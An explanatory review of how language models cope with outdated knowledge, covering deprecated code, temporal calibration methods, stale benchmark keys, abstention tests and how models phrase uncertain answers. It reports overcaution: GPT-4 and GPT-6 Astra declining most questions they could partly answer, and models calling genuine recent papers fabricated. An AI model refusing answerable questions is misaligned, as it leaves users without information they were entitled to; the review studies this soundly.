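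A function is deprecated when it still works but its maintainers advise against using it and plan to remove it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PyTorch, whose maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. Code with the old names stays online and can end up in training data. Earlier research cited in the paper found that programmers eventually replace only 22% of outdated uses.

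Wang and colleagues gave seven models 28,125 pieces of unfinished code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models used deprecated functions 25–38% of the time. The rate depended strongly on whether the surrounding code was outdated. All seven models, of which GPT-3.5 was the best known, are now old.

A more recent test covers whole toolkits instead of single functions. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) asked Google's models to write programs that use Gemini models. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old toolkits. On 117 prompts, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed only 6.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2%. These pass rates are probably much lower than they would be for an average library, because Google chose a product that it knew its models had trouble with.

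The researchers then gave the models a short guide to the current toolkits, with sample code and links to documentation that the models could open. Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose to 96.6%. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less.

A program that avoids an old toolkit may still fail, so Ashik and colleagues ran the code that 11 older models wrote for 270 real library changes. In one condition, the models received only a short description of each change. In the other, they also received the full documentation. With the documentation, the share of programs in which the model at least tried to follow the change rose from 75% to 93%. Among those programs, the share that ran without an error rose from 43% to 66%.

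Models did better with deprecated functions, where they only had to switch to a named replacement. With the description alone, GPT-4o mini tried the replacement in 40 of 45 cases, and 25 of those programs ran. With the documentation, it tried the replacement in all 45, and 40 ran.

When the models also reasoned step by step and checked their own work, only about 1% of all programs still relied solely on the old function. Most of the remaining failures came from using the new function incorrectly, for example with the wrong arguments. Current documentation therefore nearly eliminates the use of deprecated functions, provided the model receives it, but it doesn't ensure that the code works.

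The documentation also has to match the installed version. Ashik and colleagues ran each program on the release that introduced the change. In a project that uses an older release, the same documentation could lead a model to use a function that does not exist yet.

Guides for coding assistants can become outdated too. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update their copies by hand and that old ones may eventually do "more harm than good". *Codified Context* (2026) reports at least two cases of outdated guides in a large software project. In one, a specification for a game's combat system still described data fields that the developers had replaced, and the assistant wrote damage calculations based on the old fields.

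### Who records the change

The three fields differ in how easily a system can find out which version applies:

| | Statutes | Medical guidelines and reviews | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes changes | The legislature | Many separate professional bodies and review groups | The maintainers of each library |
| Is the end date official? | Yes, when the amendment takes effect | Often there is only a newer version | Yes, once a release removes the function, but often not in advance |
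| Do old versions stay in use? | Yes, for earlier acts | Mainly for judging past treatment and reading old studies | Yes, wherever an old release is installed |
| What determines the right version? | Usually the date of the act | The issuing body and the date of treatment | The installed release |

In law, the date when a version of a law stopped applying is usually clear, but the old text may be hard to obtain, as the German researchers found. A system also needs the date of the act in question, which a user may not think to mention.

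In medicine, Guan and colleagues had to use a language model to work out which guideline had replaced which. They searched only papers with free full text, so their chains of successive guidelines are incomplete. Two medical bodies may also give different advice at the same time, in which case neither guideline has replaced the other.

Software has the advantage that a program can often read the installed version from the project's files without asking the user. But its official records have gaps. The deprecation notice for `torch.lstsq` gave the time of removal only as a "future PyTorch release". Cipollone and colleagues also found that `torch.Size`, part of PyTorch since its earliest releases, was missing from the official documentation until July 2024, so a system that relied on the documentation alone would have treated it as new.

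## Lowering confidence as facts age

Often nobody has recorded whether a fact still holds. A system can then aim for temporal calibration by estimating how likely the fact is to have changed and lowering its confidence to match. The system must estimate how long each fact stays true, and its developer needs a way to check that the lowered confidence is more accurate than the original.

### Expected calibration error

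The usual check is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers by confidence, divide them into buckets, often ten of equal size, and compare the average confidence in each bucket with the share of right answers:

ECE = (1/B) × Σ |average confidence in bucket b − accuracy in bucket b|

Here B is the number of buckets. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, and two buckets are enough:

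| Bucket | Average confidence | Right at the cutoff | Gap | Right three years later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most confident answers | 0.9 | 7 of 10 | 0.2 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Ten least confident answers | 0.5 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 | 5 of 10 | 0.0 |

The ECE, which is the average of the two gaps, rises from 0.15 to 0.20 as three of the facts change. But the gap in the second bucket shrinks, because the model was initially underconfident about those answers.

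A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users pick out the right answers. For example, a model that gets 17% of its answers right and assigns 17% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

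### What dates in the training text changed

Dhingra and colleagues tried to improve temporal calibration during training. They further trained a version of Google's T5 model with about 740 million parameters on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. They blanked out names and dates in the text and trained the model to fill them in. They gave one copy of the model only the sentence, and gave another the sentence and the year of the article, in the form "year: 2014".

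The dated copy did better on facts from the training years and on those from 2019 and 2020, where it scored 22.2 out of 100 for matching the right answer, compared with 19.8 for the other copy. Neither copy could name anyone who had taken over a post after 2018, but the dated copy was better at carrying unchanged facts forward.

To test confidence, the researchers took facts that each copy had answered correctly for 2018 and changed the year in the prompt to years from 2019 to 2029. Confidence in the 2018 answer fell in both copies. In the dated copy, it fell noticeably faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not, apparently because that copy had learned that some kinds of fact change often.

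A second test used 86 handwritten sentences about the future, such as "In 2022, the Space Needle will be in" and "In 2022, the NBA All-Star Game will be in", each ending in a blank. The researchers measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. A T5 model without the news training had the same low entropy for every kind of sentence and every year, so it was as sure about a sports event years ahead as about a landmark. Both news-trained copies were least certain about the things that change most. The dated copy's certainty about things that rarely or never change stayed steady until 2022, then fell, even for landmarks.

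The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers chose the 86 sentences themselves and entropy also depends on how many answers are possible, regardless of time. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) offers broader support for part of the idea. Across 18 models, the probability assigned to a fact was highest when the prompt gave a date within the period when the fact was true, and it declined gradually as the date moved away. But a model can learn when a past presidency ended by reading about it, which it can't do for a change after its cutoff.

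### Multiplying confidence by the chance that a fact has lasted

Zhang and Choi left the question-answering model as it was and corrected its confidence afterwards. Their method works in three steps:

1. A converter turns the question and the model's answer into a statement.
2. A second, small language model (BERT) reads the statement, followed by the word "lasting" and two blanks. It gives a probability to each of 13 durations.
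3. The system adds up the probabilities of all durations at least as long as the time since the first model's training, and multiplies the original confidence by the sum.

As a formula, with c for the original confidence and m for the time elapsed:

adjusted confidence = c × P(duration ≥ m)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that someone coaches a team, and the duration model gives a 15% probability that the fact lasts one year, 25% that it lasts two years, 35% five years and 25% ten years. Three years after training, the chance that the fact still holds is 35% + 25% = 60%, so the adjusted confidence is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Six years after training, only the ten-year case remains, and the confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23.

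The multiplication makes sense because the answer is right today if it was right at the time of training and has not changed since. (It ignores the small chance that a wrong answer has become right.)

Zhang and Choi trained a model to predict how long facts stay true, using facts with start dates from Wikidata and phrases from news stories, such as one about a goalkeeper who had signed a 12-month contract. On facts taken from real searches, 65% of the model's predictions were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a program that always predicted the average.

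They then applied the method to the two systems whose confidence had become inaccurate between 2018 and 2021. T5 answers from memory, while DPR looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the results for 2021. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| Adjustment | T5: ECE | T5: AUROC | DPR: ECE | DPR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
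| Predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Zero confidence for facts known to have changed | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

The method roughly halved the error in both systems, but subtracting the same amount from every answer achieved 63% of that improvement in T5 and 88% in DPR. That amount still came from the duration model, because the researchers matched the total reduction in confidence. In T5, the method did not improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. The case for treating each fact differently, which is the purpose of temporal calibration, therefore rests on fairly small differences.

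DPR also improved in a way that the ECE does not capture. The researchers set a confidence threshold above which 55% of answers were right in 2018. By 2021, only 22% of DPR's answers above it were right. Lowering confidence using the predicted durations raised this share to 43.5%, compared with 26% for the uniform reduction. For T5, the share rose only from 27% to 29%. These figures are rough because there were only 322 questions, and only some of the answers passed the threshold.

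An alternative is to update the documents. When Zhang and Choi gave DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.6%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.370. They conclude that adjusting confidence may make it more accurate than a new corpus would. That was true of DPR, whose accuracy improved little with the newer Wikipedia. Recent models with web search answer most questions about changed facts correctly, so updating the documents would probably work better today.

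Predicted durations can also help a system decide when to search. In one experiment, DPR searched the 2021 Wikipedia if a fact was at least 50% likely to have changed, and T5 answered from memory if not. The combination answered 20.5% of questions correctly while searching on fewer than half of them, compared with 19.6% when searching every time.

### When the clock starts

The formula compares a fact's whole duration with the time since training, but a fact may already have been old when training ended. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a volcano last erupted in Iceland. The 2018 answer was 2010, and the duration model reasonably predicted that such an answer lasts ten years. Only three years had passed since training, so the confidence stayed high. But ten years from 2010 is 2020, and a volcano erupted in March 2021. Zhang and Choi knew about this weakness and left start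 dates out for simplicity.

How long a fact stays true may also change over time. According to the paper, the record for world's tallest building is now broken more often than it used to be. Some facts stop changing altogether. The duration model predicted that the number of episodes of *Touching Evil* would change within a year, although the series had ended.

### Tests on later models

Both of those systems are now very old, and no published test seems to have tried the same method on a leading model of 2026. Even recent studies of confidence tend not to cover this problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes Anthropic's Sonnet 5, but its factuality tests leave out claims whose truth changes over time.

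The closest later test is in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the study that found traces of change in the activations of six open models with at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between 2022 and 2024. The study tested whether ordinary signs of low confidence, such as high entropy or answers that vary between attempts, could identify facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. These methods did about as well as guessing, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56.

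A model can be confident in an outdated answer because it learned that answer well. Among the wrong answers that named someone who had left the post before the knowledge cutoff, 31% had lower entropy (indicating higher confidence) than the median correct answer. Any method that discounts the model's own confidence therefore relies almost entirely on the discount to catch outdated facts.

A much simpler method did better without looking at the model at all. It counts how often a fact changed before the cutoff and assumes that it will go on changing at the same rate:

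chance of a change = 1 − exp(−ρ × t)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year and t is the number of years since the cutoff. If a club has changed coach every two years, ρ is 0.5, and the chance of a new coach after three years is 78%. For a post that gets a new holder once a decade, the chance of a change over the same period is 26%. An original confidence of 0.9 would fall to 0.20 for the coach and 0.67 for the other post.

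This formula scored 0.709 on the 92% of questions about facts that had changed before. It could not distinguish between facts that had never changed, because a rate of zero gives them all the same chance of change. The probe that reads the activations scored 0.905 on the first group and 0.777 on the second, so it must use more than the rate of past changes.

The researchers used these scores to choose which answers to check, not to correct stated confidence. Checking a random fifth of a system's answers would catch about 20% of the outdated ones. Choosing that fifth with the probe caught 63%, compared with 49% for the rate formula and 45% for entropy. Entropy did surprisingly well in this comparison. In a second one, set up differently, the best method based on confidence caught only 34%, while the probe caught 66%. The probe needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders could use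 only the rate formula on a proprietary model, and they would first need a dated history of each fact.

### Predicting how often an answer changes

Where there is no such history, a model could use the question itself to estimate how quickly the answer changes. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) considers only whether the answer can change. It introduces a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages, some with stable answers and some without, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. It then uses the classifier to improve estimates of whether a model knows an answer.

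How much to lower confidence in a fact as it ages depends on how fast that kind of fact changes. An interest rate and a head of state both change, but at very different speeds. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". They also marked 1,121 questions whose rate of change depends on the circumstances. For instance, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but does not change between them.

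Six open models then had to name the class from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B did best, with 52% correct when the prompt included examples. Most errors were small, and Qwen2.5 72B reached 81% when neighbouring classes counted as correct.

How much a small error in estimating how long an answer stays true matters depends on the time since the model's cutoff. If the cutoff was a year ago, it makes little difference whether the estimate is a few weeks or a month, because the answer has probably expired either way. But mistaking "a few years" for "many years" could lead to false confidence in an answer that should be doubted.

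The models had more trouble when the circumstances changed. Each question in this test came with two short descriptions of a situation, and the right class was different for each. Gemma chose the right class about 47% of the time for the first description and 45% for the second, but got both right for only 14.8% of the questions. If its success on one description had been independent of its success on the other, it would have gotten both right about 21% of the time. It probably fell short because it often gave the same class for both descriptions, so at least one answer had to be wrong.

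The labels are uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the most frequent class became its label. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 76% of a sample of 240 questions, or 81% counting neighbouring classes as matches. The best models may be closer to human judgement than their scores indicate, or they may just share Llama's biases. None of the six is a leading model as of late 2026.

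### Exponential decay and the weakest document

Retrieved documents need a similar discount, because an answer can rest on a page that is years old. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, give each document a validity that shrinks with age:

validity = q × exp(−β × age)

Here q is the reliability of the source and β is the decay rate for that type of fact. The system caps its confidence in an answer at the validity of the weakest document it used. With β at 0.001 per day and fully reliable sources, a ten-day-old page has a validity of 0.99 and a 700-day-old page has a validity of 0.50. An answer that relies on both can have a confidence of at most 0.50. If the cap is too low, the system requests newer data.

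The cap follows from the rule that a chain of reasoning is no stronger than its weakest premise. If anything, the cap is generous, because two independent premises that each have a 70% chance of holding have only a 49% chance of both holding, while the cap is 70%. But the rule makes sense only when the answer needs every document. If a new page and an old page both name the same chief executive, the new one is enough, and the old one should not lower the confidence.

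In the paper's own test, the cap did not work. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 897 questions about news articles and got 49% right. The validity score had an AUROC of 0.479 for separating right answers from wrong ones, slightly worse than guessing, while the model's own confidence scored 0.556. Syed and colleagues point out that the system flagged 84 of the 341 confident wrong answers (25%). However, it flagged 29% of all answers, so it caught confident wrong answers slightly less often than it flagged answers overall.

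They attribute the result to the choice of passages, which were all relevant to the question and so varied little in validity. The questions may also have been a poor fit for a score based only on age, which treats a 2020 article about a 2020 event as if it expires, though it does not.

The case for separate rates is stronger. On the records of 100 hospital patients, the system found the right diagnosis best with no decay, while laboratory results needed the fastest decay. Surprisingly, vital signs needed almost as little decay as diagnoses. Evidently, a decay rate that works well for finding a record doesn't always match how quickly the reading stops being true.

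### Facts that have already lasted

Exponential decay assumes a constant risk of change. A fact that has stood for ten years is then as likely to change next year as one from last week. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, tested this assumption on the histories of 107 Wikipedia articles, using methods that statisticians developed for survival times. The chance that a piece of text survives to age t is

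S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

This is the Weibull curve. The scale τ sets how long the text tends to last, and the shape κ sets how the risk changes with age. The risk falls with age if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. If κ is exactly 1, the risk is constant and the curve is exponential.

In every group of Wikipedia text to which Karhade fitted the curve, κ was well below 1. For a group made up mainly of the opening sentences of articles, τ was 181 days and κ was 0.353. These values give the following chances of lasting one more year:

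| Age of the sentence | Fitted curve | Constant risk with the same first year |
|---|---|---|
| New | 28% | 28% |
| 1 year | 70% | 28% |
| 2 years | 78% | 28% |
| 5 years | 86% | 28% |
| 10 years | 91% | 28% |

The risk that a sentence will be replaced can fall with age because the sentences most likely to be replaced go first. Suppose half of all sentences are badly written and editors soon replace them, while the other half never change. After a year, nearly all the remaining sentences belong to the second half, so old sentences are less likely to be replaced as a group, even though the risk for each one hasn't changed.

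The same calculation is a possible remedy for the Icelandic volcano problem. If a fact was a years old when training ended m years ago, the chance that it still holds is S(a + m)/S(a). With the fitted values, an original confidence of 0.9 would fall one year after training to 0.25 for a sentence that was new when training ended and to 0.77 for one that was five years old. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a language model.

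The percentages in the table also measure changes to sentences, and an editor can rewrite a sentence completely without altering a fact in it. Karhade counted a change whenever the embedding of the new text was far enough from that of the old text. The entries in Wikipedia's summary boxes are closer to single facts, and only 37% of them changed at all, compared with 92% of opening sentences. Karhade also used at most 50 versions of each article, so short-lived changes may be missing. A log-normal curve fitted the data better than the Weibull, although it also shows the risk of change falling with age after an early peak.

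In simulated data, applying a single rate of decay to all knowledge cut the ranking score for the top five results from 0.274 with no decay to 0.015. Using separate decay curves for different kinds of knowledge raised the score to 0.260, still slightly lower than with no decay.

Some facts become more likely to change as they age. Karhade found this pattern in simulated medical records for chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give for a planned number of cycles. Facts about who holds an elected post with term limits should follow the same pattern. *Chronocept* (2025) proposes a more flexible curve, with separate settings for when a statement is most likely to hold, how long it holds and how lopsided the rise and fall are. But no smooth curve suits the question about the next Summer Olympics, because its answer changes on a date known years ahead.

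### Answer keys that go out of date

Every test of confidence needs an answer key, and answer keys go out of date too. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular question sets against the web in July 2025. One answer key still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

| Benchmark | Released | Questions whose answer can change | Outdated among those | Outdated in the whole benchmark |
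|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The effect on an overall score is small, but it can be large in a test that uses only facts that can change. The true shares may also be somewhat lower. The program that searched for current answers was right about 90% of the time, so some of the answer keys it contradicted were probably still correct.

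Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the answer key was outdated. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, 24% of the changeable questions in Natural Questions. That figure is hard to believe because only 24% of those keys were outdated, so the model would have had to know nearly every answer that had changed. Yet it gave the current answer to just 37% of the changeable questions overall, which means it would have correctly answered only about 17% of those whose answers had not changed. More likely, the language model comparing the answers was inconsistent and sometimes rejected a key that meant the same as the current answer.

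Another problem with BoolQ is that it supplies a passage with each question, and the passages are as old as the answer keys. Qwen2.5 7B agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the key when it answered without the passage, but adding the passage shifted the balance to the key by 12 percentage points.

An outdated answer key is especially harmful in a test of calibration. If the key still lists China as the most populous country, a model that answers "India" with 95% confidence is marked wrong and looks overconfident, while one that answers "China" with the same confidence looks well calibrated. A developer who adjusted a model's confidence to fit such a key would be training it to be confident in outdated facts.

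## How models tell users that an answer may be outdated

Most users never see a confidence score, so they can judge how far to trust an answer only by its wording.

### Four kinds of reply

Suppose a model's training data ends in late 2025 and its search tool is off. In April 2026, someone writes that PayPal has replaced its chief executive, Alex Chriss, and asks who runs the company now. The model could reply in four ways:

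| Reply | If Chriss has left | If Chriss is still in the post |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain answer:** "Alex Chriss runs PayPal." | The user may believe something false and sees no reason to check. | The user gets the right answer at no cost. |
| **Dated answer:** "As of late 2025, Alex Chriss ran PayPal." | The statement is true, but the user has to look for a successor. | The user gets the right answer and may check it needlessly. |
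| **Abstention:** "I can't tell who runs PayPal now." | The user has to look it up but believes nothing false. | The user misses a correct answer that the model could have given. |
| **Denial:** "PayPal has not replaced Alex Chriss." | The user may give up a true belief and distrust the source of it. | The user learns that the report was wrong. |

A denial does the most harm when the fact has changed, because it contradicts correct information the user already has. Replies can also mix these types, as when Perplexity's answer about Nicolás Maduro combined an "as of" date with a denial.

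The choice between a plain answer and an abstention depends on how likely a change is and how much an error matters. Let p be the chance that the answer has changed, L the loss from acting on an outdated answer, and c the cost of looking it up. A plain answer then costs the user p × L on average and an abstention costs c, so abstention is better when

p > c / L

If an error would cost €200 and checking takes €2 worth of time, the model does better to abstain once the chance that the answer has changed exceeds 1%. In a pub quiz, answering without a warning is nearly always better.

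A model rarely has information about what is at stake for the user. An answer that gives the date of its information leaves the user, who knows the stakes, to decide whether to rely on it, but the user then has to guess how quickly such facts change. In 2023, Zhang and Choi criticised ChatGPT's replies for warning that an answer might have changed without indicating how likely that was.

A model's stated cutoff can also mislead users, because the effective cutoff for a particular source may be years earlier. When an answer comes from a retrieved page, the page's date is more informative than the model's cutoff.

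### GPT-4's caveats in 2023

In May 2023, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 the 322 time-dependent questions from their confidence study. It declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of those whose answers had not. They concluded that GPT-4 declined too often.

However, GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021, so the model could have learned nearly all of those changes. The split shows which answers tend to change, but doesn't show which of GPT-4's answers were outdated in May 2023. Some of the "unchanged" answers had probably changed by then, and declining to answer those questions was reasonable.

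Zhang and Choi also counted a reply as declining if it mentioned the cutoff or real-time information. They give two ChatGPT replies as examples. One named Joe Biden as president as of September 2021, which was still correct. The other named the Milwaukee Bucks as basketball champions as of the same date, although the Golden State Warriors had won the title since. Both replies counted as declining, but a user would have learned something from either because each gave an answer and its date.

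### What abstention tests count

Later tests have kept this broad definition. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer directly. A language model judged the replies and was instructed to count an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the cutoff as an abstention. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses almost the same instructions. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), by contrast, a model abstains with a reply such as "No Answer". A high abstention rate under the broad definition could therefore mean that a model gives useful dated answers or that it refuses to answer.

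To find questions with outdated answers, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the 28 October and 18 December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a question set that its makers keep up to date. If an answer had changed between the two versions, the model was supposed to abstain.

This method misses earlier changes. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023. If an answer changed in spring 2024 and then stayed the same, the benchmark treats the question as answerable and counts a cautious reply from Llama as a mistake.

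The small Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95% of the questions with outdated answers, some of which came from a second collection. This was its best result among the benchmark's six types of question. On a reduced version of the benchmark, it abstained on only 74% of such questions, so the rate depends heavily on which questions are included. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with human reviewers on 88% of a sample of replies.

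On the FreshQA questions, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less often when they should have abstained. This may be because a model that has learned more facts is more likely to have an outdated answer to give.

Training models to reason at length before answering made abstention rarer. The table compares two reasoning models with the models they were built from:

| Original model | Abstained when it should | Reasoning version | Abstained when it should |
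|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | s1.1 | 43% |

The average drop in abstention is 24 percentage points across all types of question, including maths problems with missing information, so the drop for outdated answers alone may be larger or smaller. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question and then left it out of the final answer. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained 66% of the time, about as often as most of the larger models without reasoning training, so reasoning does not have to reduce abstention.

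Zhang and Choi measured what the models wrote, as did Kirichenko and colleagues. Neither study tested whether a date or a caveat changes what readers believe.

### A cautious model in 2026

All of those models are now old. Li and colleagues tested a current one, GPT-6 Astra, on a version of their finance test that let models answer "I don't know". On 1,800 questions about January to September 2026, it declined 96.4% and got 98.4% of the rest right. It therefore almost never gave a wrong answer, but it answered only about 65 questions.

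When the model had to pick one of the four options, it got 53.8% right. Guessing would have scored 25%. If the model had known a share k of the answers and guessed the others at random, then

k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.538

which gives k = 0.38. This is a rough estimate, because a model can also rule out some options without knowing the answer. Still, GPT-6 Astra seems to have declined many questions that it could have answered. Its training data covered the first four of the nine months.

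This much caution may be right for someone about to trade shares, but most other users would have found an answer with a date attached more useful than "I don't know". The test did not offer that option. By listing "I don't know" as a choice, it also indicated that declining was allowed, so the result does not show how often GPT-6 Astra would decline in an ordinary conversation.

### Genuine papers that models called fabricated

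The opposite error is to treat anything unfamiliar as false. *HALLMARK* measured this by asking models to judge from memory whether references to scientific papers were valid or hallucinated, with "uncertain" as a third option. The task has a practical use because conferences now screen submissions for references that language models have invented.

The researchers compared genuine papers from 2021–2023 with 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine papers that a model called hallucinated, leaving out those it called uncertain. The table shows seven of the twelve models:

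| Model | Training cutoff given in the study | False alarms, 2021–2023 papers | False alarms, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 23% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 at the latest | 13% | 12% |
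| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 at the latest | 7% | 7% |

A later cutoff helps, but it does not explain the differences between models. The two Gemini models have the same cutoff, yet Flash raised more than twice as many false alarms about recent papers as Pro. Qwen3-235B did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, even though its cutoff is nine months later.

GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 28% of the papers from 2024, all of which appeared before its cutoff. Most of these errors probably come from a general tendency to reject references, because it also flagged 23% of the older papers. It flagged 57% of the papers from 2025, some of which appeared before its cutoff. GPT-5.1 flagged 99% of the 2025 papers.

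*HALLMARK* infers from the Claude models' behaviour that their low rates are mainly due to how Anthropic trained them to handle uncertainty. Another explanation is possible because of the cutoffs used in the study. The researchers estimated Sonnet 4.6's cutoff from its release date, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the model's training data runs to January 2026, so it may have seen many of the "recent" papers in training.

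To test this, the researchers gave three models the titles and years of 150 of the recent papers and asked for the authors. Opus 4.7 could name them for 29% of the papers, but it accepted 84% of the rest as real. Sonnet 4.6 accepted only half of the papers whose authors it could not name and called about a quarter uncertain. GPT-5.1 could not name any paper's authors and called 92% of the papers hallucinated. Opus 4.7 may have recognised some titles without knowing the authors, but it does not seem to treat unfamiliar papers as fabricated. It also did not accept every reference, and caught 72% of the fabricated ones in the recent set.

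When few references are fabricated, even a low false-alarm rate means that many of the flagged references are genuine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recent references are fabricated, the 2% share that the researchers consider realistic. At the rates above, GPT-5.1 would flag 19 of the fabricated references and 744 genuine ones. Opus 4.7 would flag 14 fabricated references and 72 genuine ones, so about five in six of the references it flagged would be genuine.

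The exact rates are unstable. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking. The researchers repeated the test on the older papers in September 2026, using the same prompt and model name as in May, and Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% to 15%.

When Sonnet 4.6 could make up to five database lookups per reference, its false-alarm rate on the older papers rose from 13% to 43%. Models with lookups tended to reject a paper as soon as one database had no record of it, but no single database covers everything. Some take weeks or months to add new papers, so rejecting papers this way would cause even more false alarms with recent ones. A better rule is to call a reference uncertain when one database lacks it, and hallucinated only when several do or when the details contradict each other.

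### Reminding a model of its cutoff

The researchers also tried adding a short note to the prompt. It told the model that its training data had a cutoff and that it should answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer, or "if you cannot recall the paper with confidence". The false-alarm rates in the table again leave out the papers that a model called uncertain:

| Model | False alarms on recent papers, without the note | With the note | "Uncertain" on recent references, with the note | "Uncertain" on older references, with the note |
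|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% | 0% | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 0% | 99.8% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 47% | 19% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 10% | 49% | 9% |

The two zeros mean little. Qwen3-235B gave a definite verdict on only one of the 448 recent references, and GPT-5.1 on about 25. Both models had replaced denial with abstention, and they abstained on many older papers too. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reacted to the note. Only Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious about recent references while still judging most of the older ones. (Its rate without the note is higher than in the previous table because the researchers ran this test two months later.)

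*HALLMARK* treats the abstentions on older papers as a failure to tell old from new, but the wording of the note is partly responsible. The instruction was to answer "uncertain" whenever a model could not recall a paper, whatever its age, and the note did not include the date when the training data ended. A note with that date and no mention of recall would be a fairer test of whether a model can take account of its cutoff.

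### What developers tell their models

In 2023, OpenAI's documentation recommended a system prompt that gave GPT-4 its knowledge cutoff and the current date. Zhang and Choi used this prompt in their test. The prompt included no instructions for using the dates.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is more general. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, one of them honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions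 and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

A model that is truthful about its uncertainty should not flatly deny an event that may have happened after its cutoff. But this principle does not determine whether the model should give a dated answer or abstain. OpenAI has also not yet reached this goal. The company says its current models do not fully reflect its updated Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

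Anthropic published a system prompt for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 that instructed the model to answer questions about current matters, such as who holds an office, with the latest information it had and to add that things might have changed since. Anthropic also instructed the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt with a similar passage, which gave December 2023 as the date of the model's last update and included an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from that month would. Models abstained more often with this prompt, and needless abstentions did not increase much. The prompt also included instructions to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question false assumptions, so the passage about the date may have contributed little to the improvement.

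A model that followed Anthropic's rule would not have told Brian Barrett that the raid on Caracas never happened, but it would still have needed a search to confirm the raid.

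## Who is responsible for an outdated answer

A rule like Anthropic's limits the harm once a model lacks current information, but parties other than the model's developer could often have prevented the outdated answer. These are the search provider, the organisation that runs the assistant and owns its retrieval corpus, the publisher of the old page, and the user. Each sees a different part of the process, and the one who notices an error often can't correct it.

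### What each party can see and fix

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see | Can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results, how often the model searches | Changes in a customer's own files | The cutoff, the decision to search, the wording of doubtful answers |
| Search provider | The age of its stored copies, the dates in its index | Whether the model read a result correctly | Stale copies, ranking, missing dates in the results |
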